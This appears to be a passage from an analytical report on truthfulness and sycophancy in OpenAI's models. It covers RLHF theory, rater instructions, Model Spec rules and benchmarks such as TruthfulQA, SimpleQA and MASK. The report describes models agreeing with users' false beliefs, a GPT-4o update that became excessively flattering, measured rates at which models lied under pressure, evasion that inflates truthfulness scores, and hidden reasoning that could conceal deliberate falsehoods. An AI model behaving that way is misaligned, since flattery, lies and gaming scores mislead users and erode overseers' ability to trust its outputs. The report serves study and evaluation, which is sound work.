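Raters can also prefer an answer they know is false, perhaps because it is kinder to the person who asked. Shapira and colleagues worked out when such a preference makes a model more sycophantic. They consider prompts where the user reveals a false belief, for example by asking whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adding that it probably does. In the simplest version of the theory, every possible answer either agrees with the belief or corrects it.

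Let p be the share of answers that agree before the reinforcement learning starts. Training, as before, reweights each answer by exp(βr). Let M₁ be the average of exp(βr) over the agreeing answers, and M₀ the average over the correcting ones, counting each answer according to how often the starting model gives it. After training, the share that agree is

p M₁ / (p M₁ + (1 − p) M₀),

and the change from the starting share is

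p (1 − p) (M₁ − M₀) / (p M₁ + (1 − p) M₀).

If the starting model sometimes agrees with the false belief and sometimes corrects it, everything in the second expression except M₁ − M₀ is positive. Agreement therefore rises exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀, that is, when the exponentially weighted reward is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones.

When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change is approximately

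β p (1 − p) × (mean reward of agreeing answers − mean reward of correcting answers).

Under weak pressure, then, the direction depends only on which group has the higher average reward.

Suppose that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 62% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the gap in reward is the logarithm of the odds, log(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.5. Suppose also that all agreeing answers have the same reward, and all correcting answers have the same lower reward. At β = 2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(2 × 0.5), or about 2.72. A model that agreed 30% of the time before training would then agree 0.3 × 2.72 / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7) = 54% of the time. If the raters had favoured corrections by the same margin, its agreement would have fallen to 14%.

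| Before training | Raters' preference | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees 30% of the time | 62% for agreement | 41% | 54% | 76% |
| Agrees 30% of the time | 62% for correction | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Agrees 1% of the time | 62% for agreement | 1.6% | 2.7% | 6.9% |

The factor p(1 − p) explains the last row. It is 0.21 for a model that agrees 30% of the time and about 0.01 for one that agrees 1% of the time, so a model that gives the right answer almost regardless of what the user thinks loses little accuracy. The effect should be largest on questions where the model's answers vary. But this protection weakens as the pressure grows. At β = 10, the model that began at 1% would agree 60% of the time.

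In this theory, the model leans towards whatever the user believes. Shapira and colleagues note that raters could favour agreement on prompts from both sides of a dispute, in which case conservative and progressive users would each hear falsehoods that match their politics. Musk, however, thinks ChatGPT gives everybody the same politically correct answer. The first theorem can cover this too, because it applies to any measurable behaviour in an answer, including stating the politically acceptable falsehood. If the raters' choices gave such answers more exponentially weighted reward, the model would give them to everyone. The theorem can therefore support Musk's version, but only with evidence that raters prefer such answers.

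### Where the gap in reward comes from

Optimisation needs a gap in reward between agreeing and correcting answers, and Shapira and colleagues trace that gap to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create it. If the raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry rule and there is enough data, the gap in mean reward equals the logarithm of the odds that raters pick the agreeing answer, averaged over all such pairs.

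Sycophancy does not necessarily grow when raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 62% of the time, while the tenth is so grovelling or absurd that it wins only once in 200 comparisons. Agreement still wins about 56% of the time overall. But the log-odds of winning are about +0.5 for the ordinary agreeing answers and −5.3 for the terrible ones, giving a weighted average of −0.09. Because this average is negative, very weak training would make the model slightly less sycophantic.

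This exception matters less than it seems to, because exponential weighting almost eliminates the terrible answers under any substantial optimization pressure, while the ordinary agreeing answers keep their advantage. With the same numbers, a model that agreed 30% of the time would agree 51% of the time at β = 2.

Strong training pressure can also favour the truth. Suppose that every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 99% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the other 1% are superb, with a reward of 4. Agreeing answers have the higher average reward, and at β = 1 agreement rises from 30% to 43%. At β = 2 it falls to 9%, because superb corrections now make up most answers. A company that measured sycophancy after light training could therefore overestimate or underestimate it after heavier training.

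Real preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry rule. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which raters' choices run in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. The average log-odds favour agreement, but the best-fitting reward model gives corrections a slightly higher mean reward. They also prove that if the bias towards agreement is large enough, the reward model will still favour agreement despite an imperfect fit. For instance, if all the actual and predicted probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, a log-odds bias of 0.5 still gives agreement a higher mean reward as long as the reward model's predictions are off by less than about 4.5 percentage points on average.

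Raters may favour answers that agree with a false claim because agreement feels more supportive, even when they know better, or because they share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues reason that, if the second explanation matters much, the bias should be worst when people rate answers to their own prompts, because anyone who reveals a misconception in a prompt probably believes it. They conjecture that this kind of feedback produces more sycophantic models than feedback from independent raters.

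Who rates the answers could make a large difference. In a hypothetical case, 10% of people hold a misconception. Believers pick the answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, and everyone else picks that answer 30% of the time. Independent raters would then choose agreement 35% of the time, and training on their ratings would push the model towards correcting the user. The people who wrote the prompts, who hold the misconception, would choose agreement 80% of the time, and training on their ratings would push the model towards agreeing with the user.

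Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, though a simple experiment could. Researchers would collect prompts that reveal false beliefs, then ask the people who wrote them and a group of strangers to compare the same pairs of answers. The writers would have to actually hold those beliefs, since a contractor who invents a mistaken user has no belief to defend. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers to their own questions, the preferred answers are often the more validating ones, whereas in another dataset, Community Alignment, they are often the less validating ones. This hints at an answer, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to settle the matter.

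### What the theory leaves out, and where the fault lies

The theorems describe an ideal version of RLHF, in which the reward model has unlimited data and can represent any pattern of rewards, and training reaches the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcomings of real systems could change the predicted effect.

The ideal version also treats each prompt separately, so its formula does not predict how training on one prompt changes a real model's answers to others. A model might learn a general habit of agreeing from cases where the user was right, then apply it where the user is wrong. Or it might learn to correct people from cases where raters rewarded correction.

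Outsiders also can't calculate this for ChatGPT, because they don't have OpenAI's comparisons or its β. Shapira and colleagues did measure the gap in public reward models. The reward favoured correction on most of the prompts they tested, but it favoured agreement on roughly 30 to 40%. Their evidence suggests that sycophancy is a common result of this training.

Defenders of reinforcement learning can reply that the fault lies in the ratings. The same algorithm raises agreement from 30% to 54% when raters favour agreement and lowers it to 14% when they favour correction. Ratings that favour agreement can also increase it without reinforcement learning. A company could have the model write several answers to each prompt and show the user the one the reward model scores highest. If agreeing answers always scored higher, a model that agreed 30% of the time would give an agreeing answer 76% of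 the time with four attempts, since all four would be corrections only 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

This reply is right about the direction of the change but not its size, which depends on how hard the company optimises. A 62% preference among raters is mild, and it takes strong optimisation to turn it into agreement three quarters of the time. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement that would cancel the effect while keeping the rest of the reward, so a company that can detect sycophantic answers can prevent it even when its data is biased.

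The data may also be less biased than the reply assumes. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports that people sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. But *From Preference Data to Personalization* finds that the general preference for validating answers is small, and often largest where agreement is appropriate. The second paper also attributes some of the difference between datasets to how their makers collected the ratings. If so, a preference for pleasing falsehoods depends partly on whom a company asks and what it asks them to judge. OpenAI would then still be responsible even if the fault lay in the data and not the algorithm, because it recruits the raters, writes their instructions and decides how hard to train on their ratings.

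## OpenAI's answer, and what it tells its raters and models to do

OpenAI published its main early reply, *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?*, in February 2023, two months after Musk's first post. It accepts that many complaints about politically biased or offensive answers were valid, but denies that anyone had intended such answers. It compares training a model to training a dog rather than writing a program, and says the results sometimes differ from what the company wanted. It calls the biases that emerged "bugs, not features", because OpenAI had told its raters not to favour any political group.

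The rest of the defence is that a base model repeats popular falsehoods, as GPT-3 did about broken mirrors, and human feedback corrects them. When a rater prefers the correct answer, training pushes the model away from what people usually write and towards what is true. On this view, a company that gave up human feedback would be left with a model that repeats whatever is common. InstructGPT's higher truthfulness scores support this.

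Calling a falsehood a bug settles only what the company intended, though, and the researchers' complaint does not depend on intent.

### Falsehoods that no rater rewarded

OpenAI's researchers have also argued that many false answers have nothing to do with raters' opinions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, makes this argument most fully. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI.

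They compare writing a true statement with what looks like an easier task, which is to read a statement and judge whether it is true. Any language model can do the second task after a fashion, because it gives every statement a probability, and we can count the statements above some threshold as the ones it judges true. A model that almost never wrote falsehoods would therefore also be good at recognising them. It follows that where true and false statements are hard to tell apart, a model that always answers must sometimes write false ones. For a base model whose probabilities match how often things occur in its training text, they prove that, apart from some small corrections,

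rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes in judging statements,

where half the statements in the judging test are true and half are random errors.

Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as their main example. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help a model work out the next person's, so it has to have seen each one often enough to retain it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in that text were true.

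Post-training could fix this by teaching the model to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues think the way developers grade their models often prevents this. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for that answer. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 50 of 100 questions. One answers "I don't know" to the rest and scores 50. The other guesses, gets five more right and scores 55, so it ranks higher despite giving 45 false answers.

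Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know". A model that is right with probability p then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, so a model that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6 points by answering. Under the usual grading it would expect to gain 0.6.

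OpenAI's announcement of the paper compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost everything, and was right 24% of the time and wrong 75%. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half the questions, and was right 22% of the time and wrong 26%. Judged only by the share of correct answers, o4-mini was slightly better, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

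I expect most of a chatbot's invented dates and references to have causes like these. But the theory doesn't excuse OpenAI much, because a developer that trains for high test scores is still rewarding answers that look good, and it chooses which tests to care about. Kalai and colleagues also didn't run an experiment showing that different grading makes a model guess less.

More importantly for Musk's accusation, this kind of error has no political slant. A model guessing a birthday it hasn't learned is equally likely to guess too early or too late. But the fact ChatGPT got wrong in Alexander's example, that men are taller than women on average, must appear in the training text thousands of times. If a model gets such a common fact wrong because the truth sounds offensive, we need another explanation, and an obvious candidate is what raters rewarded.

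### What OpenAI asked its raters to reward

Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness to the user first when comparing answers for training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the finished models, because those were what the researchers really cared about. They explained that putting anything else first in training would have forced difficult decisions, such as when a model should refuse a user's request, and they left those for later work.

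The difference matters because a model learns from the training comparisons, not the final evaluation, so where helpfulness and truth conflicted, OpenAI rewarded something other than what it most wanted. Suppose a customer asks for five studies of a food supplement and only two exist. One answer lists those two, and another adds three invented ones. A rater who puts helpfulness first may well choose the longer list, and the reward model will learn to score similar lists highly. The final evaluation might count the inventions as a serious fault, but by then the model has learned to produce them.

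This supports the researchers' charge but counts against Musk's. A company set on political correctness would have told its raters to put harmlessness first, because that category covers offensive answers, but OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to do the opposite during training.

The instructions for the final evaluation include a political example. An answer should not state that Hillary Clinton has served time in prison, and if a user asks why Clinton went to jail, the model should reject the premise instead of replying that the matter is unclear. However, OpenAI allowed raters to prefer a slightly less truthful answer if it was much more helpful and little was at stake.

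The way OpenAI chose its raters gives Musk's side a stronger argument. Applicants labelled passages as sensitive or not, and OpenAI favoured those who agreed with its own researchers. Political text was among the kinds that could count as sensitive. This selects for people who share the researchers' sense of what might upset someone, and they could well share their politics too. Nineteen of the contractors later answered a survey that covered age, nationality and education, among other things, but not political views. In March 2023 Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the bias of human raters worried him most, and that choosing them was the part OpenAI understood least.

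OpenAI published part of its guidance for ChatGPT's raters along with the February 2023 statement. It told raters that the model should not side with a political party or judge one group as good or bad. If a user asked about a controversial topic, the model should offer to describe what various people and movements think. If a user asked it to argue for a position, it should generally comply unless the position was inflammatory or dangerous. For example, it should argue for using more fossil fuels if asked, without adding qualifiers.

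That is nearly the request ChatGPT had refused when Epstein made it. The blogger Boucher (2023) complained in *Response to OpenAI's How AI Systems Should Behave* that the guidance dated from July 2022 and was hopelessly old. If the fossil fuel example was already there in July, ChatGPT's refusal in December broke an existing instruction, and "bug" is the right word for it. If OpenAI added the example after the complaints, the example shows only what the company wanted by then.

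A more troubling line that OpenAI quoted from its guidance is "avoid taking a position on controversial topics". A controversial question can have a settled answer. The public argues about whether human activity is warming the planet, despite overwhelming evidence that it is. A rater who followed the line literally would mark down a direct answer and reward a vague one, even with no political motive or dislike of the truth. This would encourage evasion rather than lying. Of everything OpenAI has published, this line is the closest to an instruction to prefer an acceptable answer to an accurate one. OpenAI promised clearer instructions about such pitfalls.

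### The Model Spec's rules on truth

In May 2024 OpenAI began publishing the Model Spec, a long description of how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), staff train models to follow it and test them against it, but write it mainly for people to read and debate. Here are the rules related to truth and how they affect a model's answers.

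| Rule | What a model should do | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't try to change anyone's mind" (2024) | Give the facts, then let the user disagree | Withholds |
| "Assume an objective point of view" | Report facts, and describe the main views on disputed questions in proportion to the evidence | Balances |
| "Do not lie" (from 2025) | Avoid untrue statements and misleading omissions | Forbids falsehood and some withholding |
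| "Don't have an agenda" (from 2025) | Never steer users by hiding facts or refusing to discuss a subject | Forbids withholding |
| "Don't be sycophantic" (from 2025) | Give the same facts however the user phrases the question | Forbids false agreement |
| Safety limits | Refuse certain kinds of dangerous help | Withholds |
| Confidential instructions | Decline to reveal them, but never deny that they exist | Withholds |
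| The model's own consciousness | Describe the question as unresolved | Balances, and may withhold |
| Pleasantries (2025) | Answer "how are you?" naturally, for instance with "I'm doing well" | Asserts something that may not be literally true |

Only the last rule has a model assert something doubtful, and nobody is likely to be misled by it.

The 2024 rule about changing minds deserves the most attention from critics. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* illustrated it with a user who insists that the Earth is flat. The model has already explained that scientists agree the Earth is roughly a sphere. When the user repeats the claim, OpenAI preferred a reply that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs over one that set out the evidence. Neither reply is false, but the preferred one leaves out a plain fact to keep the conversation agreeable. OpenAI called the example thorny and said it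 was still working out how a model could uphold facts without trying to change people's opinions.

By February 2025 OpenAI had moved considerably closer to its critics' position. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) stressed the freedom to explore and debate ideas "without arbitrary restrictions". Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists rules that include bans on lying and sycophancy and a statement that no topic is off limits. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* reported that the ban on lying also covers leaving out important context. The ban therefore forbids some of what this report has called paltering. McKay, in *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, noted that OpenAI now counted refusing to discuss a topic as a kind of agenda. ChatGPT's refusal to make Epstein's case was a fault by that standard.

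Critics on the left objected to the change. The A.V. Club's *OpenAI may now choose to remain neutral* complained that a chatbot asked about the Black Lives Matter movement would affirm both that Black lives matter and that all lives matter, and argued that withdrawing a protection is also a political stance. Both slogans are literally true. The dispute is over what people imply by using them, and a truthfulness rule can't settle that. On factual questions, though, a model that gives two views equal space when the evidence overwhelmingly favours one misleads people without saying anything false, which is why the Spec's phrase about proportion to the evidence matters.

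The rule on sycophancy is the easiest to test, because a researcher can ask the same factual question in several tones and check whether the facts in the answers change. It is also the rule OpenAI has most visibly broken. *SpecEval* (2025), which compares companies' published rules with their models' behaviour, cites the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering even though the Spec already discouraged flattery.

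OpenAI calls truthfulness and objectivity user-level defaults, which only an explicit instruction can override. This makes sense for users, since someone who asks for a one-sided speech or a dishonest character in a story knows what they have asked for. But companies that build products on OpenAI's models can also override these defaults, and their customers may never see the instruction. OpenAI has promised not to use hidden instructions of its own to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) encourages other companies to follow the same principle but doesn't require it.

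### Refusals, secrets and consciousness

A refusal is honest if the model is open about refusing. OpenAI explained in February 2025 that the Spec's safety limits were meant to cover every reason for refusing an otherwise permitted request. Political offensiveness alone is not supposed to be one of those reasons. In September 2025, OpenAI replaced flat refusals with what it calls safe completion, where the model helps as far as it safely can. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe this as a way to make answers near the limits more transparent. But a model can still give a false excuse, as ChatGPT did when it refused to praise Trump and claimed to be neutral.

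Confidential instructions are harder to reconcile with a ban on misleading omissions. Companies often give a model instructions that users can't see. Under the Spec, the model may keep them private but must not deny having them. That is reasonable when the instructions set a product's tone of voice or list subjects to avoid. It is much less reasonable when they tell the model to favour one side of a political dispute. Users would judge the answers differently if they knew, so keeping the instruction secret misleads them even if the model never lies.

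Early versions of ChatGPT usually said flatly that they had no feelings or consciousness. Under the 2025 Spec, a model must not confidently claim or deny that it is conscious. If a user asks, it should explain that researchers disagree and have no accepted test for consciousness.

That answer describes the research accurately, but OpenAI chose it without reference to anything the model represents about itself. If a model did represent itself as conscious, or as not conscious, the prescribed answer would hide that, and training would have taught the model to give the approved reply on a subject where nobody can check. I don't think this makes the rule wrong, since a model's reports about itself are poor evidence anyway and a neutral answer is a weaker claim than a denial. But the rule is probably the clearest published example of OpenAI deciding in advance what a model will say about a contested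 question.

### What changed in 2026

OpenAI revised the Spec again in August 2026, partly to clarify how a model should respond to questions with false or unsupported premises. It also added a section on being clear about what a model can and cannot do. Both changes concern ordinary mistakes more than politics, but trying to please users does the most harm when their question has a false premise, because the easiest way to satisfy them is to accept it.

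A larger rewrite followed on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the rules around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this value requires the model to be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. This standard is closer to honesty than to truthfulness, so a model could meet it and still be wrong.

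The new version is based on faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI distinguishes from following instructions literally. This could make models more truthful or less. Someone who asks a question usually wants the true answer, so a model that is faithful to that aim will correct their mistakes. But a model that infers what people want from their history and preferences can also use that information to tell them what they would like to hear. OpenAI seems aware of this problem, since it criticises models that optimise "for immediate approval" in the new text (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

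Mowshowitz found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The basic commitments are the same, and users can still explicitly override user-level rules. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model, or show a reader, what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. This is a serious gap for disputed political facts, because nearly everybody agrees that a model should be honest, but people disagree about what honesty requires in a particular case.

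OpenAI also said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) reported. On the day it published the rewrite, it updated the GPT-6 model that free users get in ChatGPT to make it less flattering, according to the release notes collected in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates &amp; Release Notes*. The update came more than three years after OpenAI first warned about sycophantic AI.

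### What OpenAI intended, and what outsiders cannot see

OpenAI has lied through its models, in the ordinary sense, only if somebody there knew that an answer was false and wanted users to believe it. The published documents contain no instruction to do this, and several rules forbid it. A dishonest company could publish the same rules, but they are still some evidence of what OpenAI intends. OpenAI states that the public Spec is fully consistent with the behaviour it intends, and a single leaked instruction to reward a political falsehood would disprove that.

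The documents do show that OpenAI has a motive for caution. One of the Spec's three stated goals in 2025 was to protect the company from "legal and reputational harm". That is a reason to avoid some true answers that could embarrass the company, but a weaker reason to give false ones, since those are embarrassing too once somebody posts them. If the motive shaped the training, I would look for its effects in evasions and one-sided caveats before looking for lies.

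OpenAI foresaw the problem, so its intent is not the only thing that matters. In 2022 it warned that models might learn to tell evaluators what they wanted to hear, and its February 2023 statement mentioned the risk of AI that amplifies people's existing beliefs. In 2026 it gave several reasons why its models still depart from the Spec. Training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently elsewhere. This is very close to the researchers' argument about models that learn to predict their raters. A company that foresees such a result and carries on is not lying, but it is responsible for how well it guards against that result.

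Outsiders can't check how well OpenAI's training follows its stated rules. They have part of an old set of rater instructions, but not the current ones, the preference data or the scores the reward model gives to true and false answers on political subjects. OpenAI acknowledges that the public Model Spec may leave out details and is not a full account of the training or of every internal policy. The company has also released a set of tests for compliance with the Spec and reports steady improvement on them, but the results don't show which rewards produced a model's answers.

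OpenAI also hides its reasoning models' full chains of thought, the working they write before they answer, and shows users a summary at most. The 2025 Spec gives two reasons: the reasoning may contain content that breaks the rules, and competitors could use it. Both are understandable, but if a model worked out that one answer was true and then gave another because it was more acceptable, the evidence would most likely be in the hidden reasoning.

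## How truthfulness and honesty are measured

Outsiders can't inspect the rewards OpenAI uses, but they can question its finished models and score the answers. The meaning of a score depends on which questions the testers chose, what they counted as a failure, and whether they compared the answers with the facts or with the model's beliefs.

Ouyang and colleagues measured InstructGPT's truthfulness in two ways. They gave the model tasks such as summarising a passage and counted how often it added information that wasn't in the passage. They also tested it on a set of trick questions called TruthfulQA. They conceded that the two tests covered only "a small part of what is actually meant by truthfulness".

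### Questions that people get wrong

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and politics. The questions are meant to catch "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers a model gives because people often write them. When asked what cold weather tells us about global warming, GPT-3 answered that global warming is a hoax. It also answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack.

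TruthfulQA contains questions that some people would answer falsely. The first set was tested on the largest GPT-3, and 437 questions remained after removing those it reliably got right. Another 380 similar questions were then written without being tested on the model first. Because ordinary users mostly ask easier questions, a TruthfulQA score is not an estimate of how often a chatbot misleads them.

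An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false. The standard is literal, so "Libras have friendly personalities" is false even though astrologers would agree with it. "I have no comment" counts as true, even when the model could have given the right answer. Because a model could get a perfect score by giving that reply to every question, Lin and colleagues also recorded whether each answer was informative.

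| Who answered | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| Largest GPT-3, ordinary prompt | 20% | 18% |
| Largest GPT-3, prompt encouraging truthful answers | 58% | 21% |
| Smallest UnifiedQA, a question-answering model | 58% | 8% |
| A person with internet access | 94% | 87% |

The more careful prompt nearly tripled GPT-3's truthfulness but hardly increased the number of useful true answers. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) reports that GPT-3 with this prompt answered "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions. UnifiedQA's smallest version, roughly 3,000 times smaller than GPT-3, matched its truthfulness largely by giving answers with little information. A company could therefore raise its model's truthfulness score by training it to dodge awkward questions, and readers could detect the evasion only from the second column.

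An outside researcher who checked 100 questions disagreed with 7% of the reference answers, although Lin and colleagues suspect that the researcher's haste explains some of the disagreement. Small differences between models near the top of the scale may therefore mean little.

TruthfulQA's main limitation for the dispute about OpenAI is that it tests for errors that come from imitating human text, the kind OpenAI says human feedback corrects. If training removed a hundred superstitions and added five falsehoods that raters found more acceptable, the score would probably go up.

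### The scorer and the shortcuts

Human scoring is slow, so Lin and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-3, called GPT-judge, to do it, using about 22,000 labeled answers. On types of model whose answers were not in its training data, its agreement with human scorers was mostly between 90 and 96%, but this fell to 80% when a prompt made GPT-3 write longer answers. GPT-judge often wrongly labeled qualified or indirect answers false, and the scoring was strongly biased towards rating longer answers as informative.

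Those weaknesses matter for chatbots, because human feedback tends to produce longer and more qualified answers than GPT-3 gave. Automatic scoring rated 25% of GPT-3's answers as both true and informative, compared with 69% for the largest InstructGPT model. When people did the scoring, Ouyang and colleagues called the gains "small but significant", though they also summarised them as a rough doubling. Both descriptions are more modest than the near-tripling in the automatic scores, which probably overstated the improvement. Nakano and colleagues, also at OpenAI, used human raters for WebGPT because its answers were too unlike those the scorer was trained on.

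OpenAI has since shut down GPT-judge along with the original GPT-3 models. *TruthFlow* (2025) describes prompting GPT-4 to judge the answers instead. Differences between old and new scores may therefore come from the change of judge rather than the model being tested.

Many researchers avoid judges by using a multiple-choice version, which has one right answer and four or five wrong ones. In the original procedure, the model never saw the options together. A program computed the probability the model gave each option and took the option with the highest. *New, Improved Multiple-Choice TruthfulQA* explains that people later began showing models the whole list, which allows a model to find the right answer by elimination, because many of the wrong options are paraphrases of one another. If four of five options say in different words that a broken mirror brings bad luck, and only one option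 can be right, it must be the fifth.

The wording of an answer can also reveal whether it is true. *Judging by the Cover*, an online analysis of the test, finds that 25% of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. If true and false answers were equally common, about 81% of the answers that open with a negation would be true. A model could learn to favor these answers without knowing anything about the subject of the question.

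### Credit for admitting ignorance

TruthfulQA contains questions about popular myths. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, contains 4,326 short questions, mostly about obscure facts, and each has a single undisputed answer. A judge marks every reply as right, wrong or not attempted. Google researchers found incorrect labels and repetitive questions in SimpleQA, so they produced a cleaner set of 1,000 questions called SimpleQA Verified.

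Recording the three outcomes separately is a clear improvement, but ranking models still requires combining them. The results given earlier for o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini show how much the ranking depends on how this is done. The last row adds an imaginary model that declines every question.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answered | F-score | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
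| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24% | 24 | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 46% | 30 | −4 |
| Silent model | 0 | 0 | 100 | none | 0 | 0 |

The F-score, which SimpleQA uses as its single summary, is the harmonic mean of the share right overall and the share right among attempted questions. This works out as

F = 2 × right / (all questions + questions attempted).

Each additional guess adds 1 to the F-score's denominator and, if it is right, 2 to the numerator. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. For GPT-5-thinking-mini, which has an F-score of 30%, that would be any chance above 15%.

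The last column uses the scoring method of AA-Omniscience, a test the firm Artificial Analysis introduced in late 2025. This method subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so guessing raises a model's expected score only when the guess is more likely right than wrong. But it also moves the silent model into first place. No single number can show whether a model is cautious or evasive, so the share of questions it declines should always appear beside its score.

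Calibration tests compare a model's confidence with its accuracy. A common measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence. It takes the gap between each group's average confidence and the share of its answers that were right, then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It assigns 90% confidence to half of its answers and gets 40 of those 50 (80%) right. It assigns 60% confidence to the other half and gets 20 (40%) right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 20 points, so its calibration error, the average gap, is 15 points.

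A second model also gets 60 answers right, but gives 60% confidence for every answer. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't help a reader decide which answers to trust. The Brier score partly corrects for this. It averages the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. The first model scores 0.225 and the second 0.24. The first model scores better, despite being overconfident, because its confidence gives some information about which answers are right.

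Measured calibration also depends on whether the tester uses the confidence a model expresses in words or the probability it assigns to its answer. The two can differ, as when an answer includes "I'm fairly sure" but the model gives it a low probability. A good average can also hide poor calibration on one subject, since a few dozen overconfident answers about crime or sex differences would barely change an average that includes thousands about rivers and birthdays.

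### Comparing what a model says with what it believes

None of these scores measures honesty, which Ouyang and colleagues thought they could not measure because it depends on what a model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* gets around this by asking a model about the same thing twice, once neutrally and once under pressure to say something false.

Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a question with a checkable answer, such as what the US poverty rate was in 2020 (11.4%). Testers ask the model the question neutrally three times and, if it is a yes-or-no question, add two related ones. If the replies conflict, they record that the model has no belief on the matter. They then give the model a prompt that makes a false answer useful to somebody. A second language model identifies the answer each reply gives, and a program compares the answers.

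Suppose a model, when asked neutrally, says that the poverty rate was 11%. A prompt then casts it as a press officer whose government wants a figure below 5%. If the model writes "under 5%", MASK counts that as a lie. If it praises the government without giving a figure, MASK counts that as an evasion. A model that believed the rate was 4% and said so in the press release would be honest but inaccurate.

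*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure. Some prompts create a situation that rewards lying about a well-known fact or a fact given in the prompt. Others are requests to stand by an earlier falsehood, invent statistics, continue a draft that contains false claims, or write disinformation.

In early 2025, xAI's Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o in 44.5% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). All of these models are now well out of date, so the ranking is of historical interest.

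MASK's honesty score is the share of examples in which a model doesn't lie, which again favours evasion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 73%, but no model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. At least 27 points of its score must therefore have come from examples where it evaded the question or had no settled belief. The automated scoring matched human judgements on only 86.4% of the 150 examples people checked, so the one-point difference between GPT-4o and its successor GPT-4.5 is too small to show which is more honest.

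A model that writes a dishonest press release could be seen as only following instructions. MASK's designers tried to address this by leaving out obvious fiction, silly falsehoods and stock names like "John Doe", which might look like a game or a test. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, out of role, whether its statement had been true. Its replies matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of cases, which is decent evidence that it could recognise its own falsehoods. Still, the model lied at a user's or customer's prompting, so the results don't show whether training had taught it to lie about politics when nobody asked it to.

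MASK's design also prevents it from settling Musk's charge. It ignores misleading omissions and leaves out widely debated subjects. More seriously, it treats the model's neutral answer as the model's belief. If training had taught a model to give everyone the same acceptable falsehood, the neutral answer would contain that falsehood too, and MASK would record it as an honest mistake. The related questions offer some protection, but only if training had not also changed the model's answers to them.

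### Looking for beliefs inside the model

One way around this problem is to look at the model's internal state. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers feed it statements they know to be true or false, save the activations h from one layer, and fit a simple formula to tell the two groups apart:

estimated chance that the statement is true = σ(w · h + b).

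Here σ is the same function that turns rewards into preferences. The formula is called a probe, and fitting it means choosing the weights w and the constant b. If the model's answer to a user includes the claim that nuclear power is deadlier than coal, and a reliable probe gives that claim a 5% chance of being true, the model may represent its own claim as false.

It is hard to show that the probe is reliable, because it will use whatever separates the two groups of statements. If true statements contain "not" more often, as they do in TruthfulQA, the probe may just detect negations. It may also track popular opinion instead of the truth if the two coincide in every training example. Testing it on popular misconceptions helps, since popular opinion there differs from the truth, but only for misconceptions that the researchers don't share.

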